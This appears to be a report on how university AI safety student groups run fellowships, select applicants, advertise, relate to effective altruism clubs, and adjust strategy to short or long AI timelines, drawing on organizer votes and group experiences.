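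The votes show what a small group of active organizers believed, not what works. They voted on their impressions, and because many had taught from the same curricula, they may have shared the same mistakes. Each claim that divided them drew between 7 and 12.5 votes in total, with the half votes presumably coming from people who were torn. A 9 to 2 result is good evidence of a common view, but a 7 to 5 result would have been a tie if one person had switched sides.

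### Readings, exercises and research

The organizers voted 9 to 2 that students should do the readings during a fellowship's weekly sessions, although perhaps most groups still assigned them as homework. Many students skim or skip homework, and people remember a text better if they have just read it. Some organizers recommended handing out printed copies, because students reading on a laptop tend to get distracted by other tabs.

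The Vancouver group worked this way in 2024–25. Its technical course met for two hours a week over dinner, with about an hour of silent reading, an hour of discussion and no homework. Attendance held up well compared with what Lucy and Josh heard from other groups, though they suspect the free meals may be the reason. Khire and colleagues report that the Georgia Tech organizers, whose fellows often came unprepared, are considering returning to longer sessions that include the reading.

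The drawback is that reading takes up meeting time. A group that used the full 2022 version of AGI Safety Fundamentals would have to cut the material heavily or hold four-hour meetings. At the University of Buenos Aires, most participants did the reading at home but almost none did the exercises, so the organizers compromised by splitting the room at the start of each session. Those who had prepared discussed open questions while the others got a short summary.

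Hands-on work was less popular. The organizers voted 7 to 2.5 against the claim that even introductory courses should include it, such as writing code. The project's written summary still lists hands-on content as beneficial, though it marks this as uncertain. These positions are partly compatible, because the summary also drew on the retrospectives and on discussion after the vote, and an organizer can like coding exercises without wanting them in every course. But the summary doesn't necessarily reflect the majority's view.

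The argument for coding exercises is that they attract "doers". One organizer who had combined discussion readings with a more technical curriculum thought students liked the coding assignments best. The arguments against them are that few students finish them at home and that a group can also attract practical people by showing off its members' projects.

The summary and the vote also differ on ARENA, the programming course that Georgia Tech tried and abandoned. According to the summary, such courses probably don't suit student groups, but organizers voted 5 to 3.5 against the claim that they demand too much of students to be worth running. The organizers also preferred a few long, intense sessions to short weekly ones, by 6 to 2. The Vancouver group's experience supports this preference. The group accepted 15 of 26 applicants for four hours of ARENA every Thursday evening, and most kept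 coming, but in seven weeks they got only halfway through the opening chapter. Their facilitator, a doctoral student, thought eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday would have worked better than evenings when everyone was already tired.

Organizers favored research projects as the next step after a fellowship by only 7 to 5. Groups that had tried them reported mixed results at best. Skeptics argued that undergraduates can often learn basic research skills better in a university lab, and that groups should send members to outside mentoring programs such as MATS and spend their own time on things that have to happen on campus. Supporters thought projects were worthwhile where good mentors were available. Georgia Tech's later difficulties with projects support the skeptics' view, but an organizer at the University of Chicago says student research has worked well there with experienced organizers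 managing it and outside mentors giving only a little time.

### Choosing applicants

The organizers also voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of the applicants to an introductory fellowship. They expected this to produce stronger cohorts if enough people applied. But in discussion, they preferred to judge each applicant against a standard rather than aim for a fixed acceptance rate. They liked application forms that take at least 15 minutes, since these deter people who would probably drop out anyway.

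Acceptance rates in practice depend heavily on how many people apply. Georgia Tech accepted a third of its applicants in the fall of 2025 and 77% the next spring, when it had fewer than half as many applicants. The Vancouver group accepted 32 of 58 (55%) in its first term, a slightly higher rate than most people at OASIS would have advised.

Selecting strictly makes sense only if organizers can tell who will do well. Georgia Tech's organizers doubt they can always tell, so they recommend running more fellowships whenever there are enough promising applicants. An exclusive image attracts students on some campuses and repels them on others.

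Every organizer wanted to discuss whether talent should count for more than motivation. They voted 9 to 3 against, but the claim they voted on was strict. Its example was rejecting a highly motivated student from a technical course for having no computer science or machine learning experience. Some groups had begun to require a machine learning class and at least third-year standing, while others stayed open to nearly everyone. All agreed on making exceptions for especially exciting applicants.

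The majority's view fits the Georgia Tech group's finding that nearly all of its successful members showed interest early. But when deciding whom to invest in, the group's organizers also look for ability, including impressive achievements in a student's own field, clear strategic thinking, reliability, and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes.

The organizers all agreed that full membership should be selective too, and that groups should hold members-only events and remove people who stop taking part. Many groups require applicants to have at least finished the fellowship. Some of these groups admit every applicant who has finished it, while others select among them.

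### Advertising and effective altruism

The organizers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, the clearest result on public messaging. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against a claim that groups should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, "including being ~doomy".

The claim in the second vote tied truthfulness to a gloomy tone, so someone could vote against it without favoring dishonesty. They might just think a poster is a bad place for an organizer's personal estimate of the chance of extinction. The organizers thought a group could be open about its focus while choosing among phrases such as "existential risks", "global catastrophic risks" and "risks from advanced AI". These phrases aren't equally informative, though. An organizer who expects human extinction and advertises a course on "risks from advanced AI" has said nothing false, but a student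 who learns the organizer's real view in week five may feel misled.

The Buenos Aires group presented its course as an exploration of AI's effects on society and introduced more serious topics through the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular and found that AI safety was a much bigger subject than she had expected. The Vancouver group's dispute over present-day harms, however, is a strong practical reason to be explicit from the start.

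Hayum's television remarks would not have met the majority's standard for advertising, since in the aired footage he names misinformation but no catastrophe. But the remarks are a poor test of his approach, because he was answering a reporter's questions for a short, edited news item seven months before the vote. The online courses WAISI recommended covered catastrophic risks early on, so students who took them would soon have known what the group was worried about.

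The organizers voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that joint socials with their university's effective altruism group were fine, even though many AI safety groups had started inside one. They worried that students interested in one subject would be put off by the other, and that any damage to effective altruism's reputation would hurt their groups too. Supporters of closer ties pointed out that the two groups often share organizers and can motivate each other. The Vancouver founders, for instance, looked for teammates at their university's effective altruism club. One suggested compromise was occasional joint events but no regular ones.

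The organizers were far more welcoming to other clubs. They voted 8 to 0.5 for trying to work with AI ethics clubs, and unanimously for working with general AI clubs, for example by proposing a safety paper for the club's reading group. But they warned against running joint introductory courses with a group that has a very different focus.

### If time is short

None of the 21 claims concerned timelines, the estimates of how soon AI will reach transformative or human-level ability. A group that expects this within three years has reason to recruit different people from one that expects it in fifteen. In early 2025, an organizer named Josh, apparently the co-founder of the Vancouver group, argued for a change of strategy in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*. Josh had gathered most of the ideas at the next OASIS workshop, and Jeremy Kintana, the former WAISI director,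 commented on a draft.

Josh argues that field-building has a deadline because AI may soon be able to do 99% of the jobs people can do entirely remotely. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI forecaster who at the time put the odds of this happening by the end of 2027 at about even. After that point, Josh expects AI systems to do alignment research and human researchers to be largely obsolete, so training someone who won't be ready until then would do little good.

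Josh therefore advises groups to run selective courses and small gatherings, and to concentrate on graduate students, professors and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. He thinks technical students who would need longer should consider AI governance, where there is less existing work to master. Groups could start by answering government requests for comment on AI policy, which would also show students whether they like that kind of work.

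Yixiong and Parv moved in the same direction in 2025, partly because of timelines. They estimated that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become technically useful to industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. The Georgia Tech group planned to advertise less to undergraduates, who could soon learn the same skills elsewhere.

The group kept accepting undergraduates, who made up 29% of the people it accepted the next fall and 53% in the spring. Its new reading group for graduate students had about five regulars and led to one research project. Organizers had more success with faculty. They met individually with about eight new professors, which led to several research projects, and more than six faculty members agreed verbally to contribute to a planned AI safety research center. This is encouraging for Josh's strategy and for the view, held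 by an 8 to 3 majority at OASIS, that most large groups were neglecting professors.

One reader of Josh's post doubted that graduate students deserved such priority. The reader argued that people with little experience in AI safety had produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates would often be more promising even with only two years to contribute. Josh found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to recruit.

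Josh also advises organizers who do valuable research to protect their time for it and not to give up full-time research to organize more. Josh says the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. Anderson's move from WAISI to MATS may be an example. Another reader, who had founded a club in college, regretted much of the time spent on it and wished they had built research skills and experience instead.

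The career advice organization 80,000 Hours takes nearly the opposite view. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that an hour of field-building can enable many hours of research by others, and that too few capable people do it. Most of the student organizers in Kairos's Pathfinder program have gone on to research. Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organization, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. 80,000 Hours does field-building itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the imbalance is large. Josh's advice also can't work for every organizer at once, because somebody has to run the group, and Oxford's former leader found that hardly anyone wanted to.

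### The case for planning on more time

The University of Chicago organizer disagrees with Georgia Tech's shift away from beginners. This organizer thinks giving first-year students their first research experience is among the most useful things the Chicago group does. It might help them join an AI safety organization about a year sooner, though getting there would still take three years or more. The organizer accepts that this is too slow if AI transforms the world by 2027, but thinks groups have much more leverage if that is at least five years away. It can therefore make sense to plan for the longer timeline even while thinking it less likely.

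Suppose, for example, that an organizer thinks there is a 70% chance that time is short, and that training beginners would do four times as much good if it is not. The longer scenario then contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the expected value of the training, and the shorter one contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so most of the reason to train beginners would come from the less likely scenario. The organizer would still have to compare the total with what the same hours could achieve with graduate students, who might be more useful in both scenarios.

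The Chicago organizer admits to bias, because they think short timelines are much less likely than most other organizers do and may have looked for arguments to support that view. The organizer also believes that the students most serious about short timelines tend to drop out of college, as three at Chicago have, so those who remain may as well plan for a longer future.

Georgia Tech's organizers replied that giving students their first research experience might not add much, because fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who volunteered for research with them had no exposure to technical research. The organizers thought it was more valuable to help students publish their first work on AI safety.

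The two sides also differ on how long it takes to train someone. Chin and Rodskog write that top students quite often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months, though they give no figures for how many do. The Chicago estimate is for first-year students with no research experience, so both claims could be true. But Chin and Rodskog's claim suggests that recruiting the right undergraduates could be worthwhile even if time is short.

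More recent forecasts are consistent with both strategies. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people at a February 2026 summit on existential risk estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. A student who started in fall 2026 and needed three years would therefore probably be ready in time, but with a substantial risk of being too late. Because the question included manual jobs, the dates for research and other computer work would be somewhat earlier; one respondent put the difference at one to three years. The respondents were also a selected group, since people who expect AGI to take many decades have less reason to become leaders in AI safety.

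Josh's strategy still leaves room for a group meant to help students "year after year", as Hayum put it. Josh advises organizers to choose successors early and write down how everything works, because timelines may be longer than expected and restarting a group that has shut down is much harder than handing over an active one. A surviving group could also support students who become frightened by AI progress, which Josh thinks might become its most important function. But someone who accepts Josh's timelines would spend most of their time on people who are nearly ready now, while the Chicago organizer would keep devoting time to first-year students. WAISI does some of both, running introductory courses and advanced reading groups.
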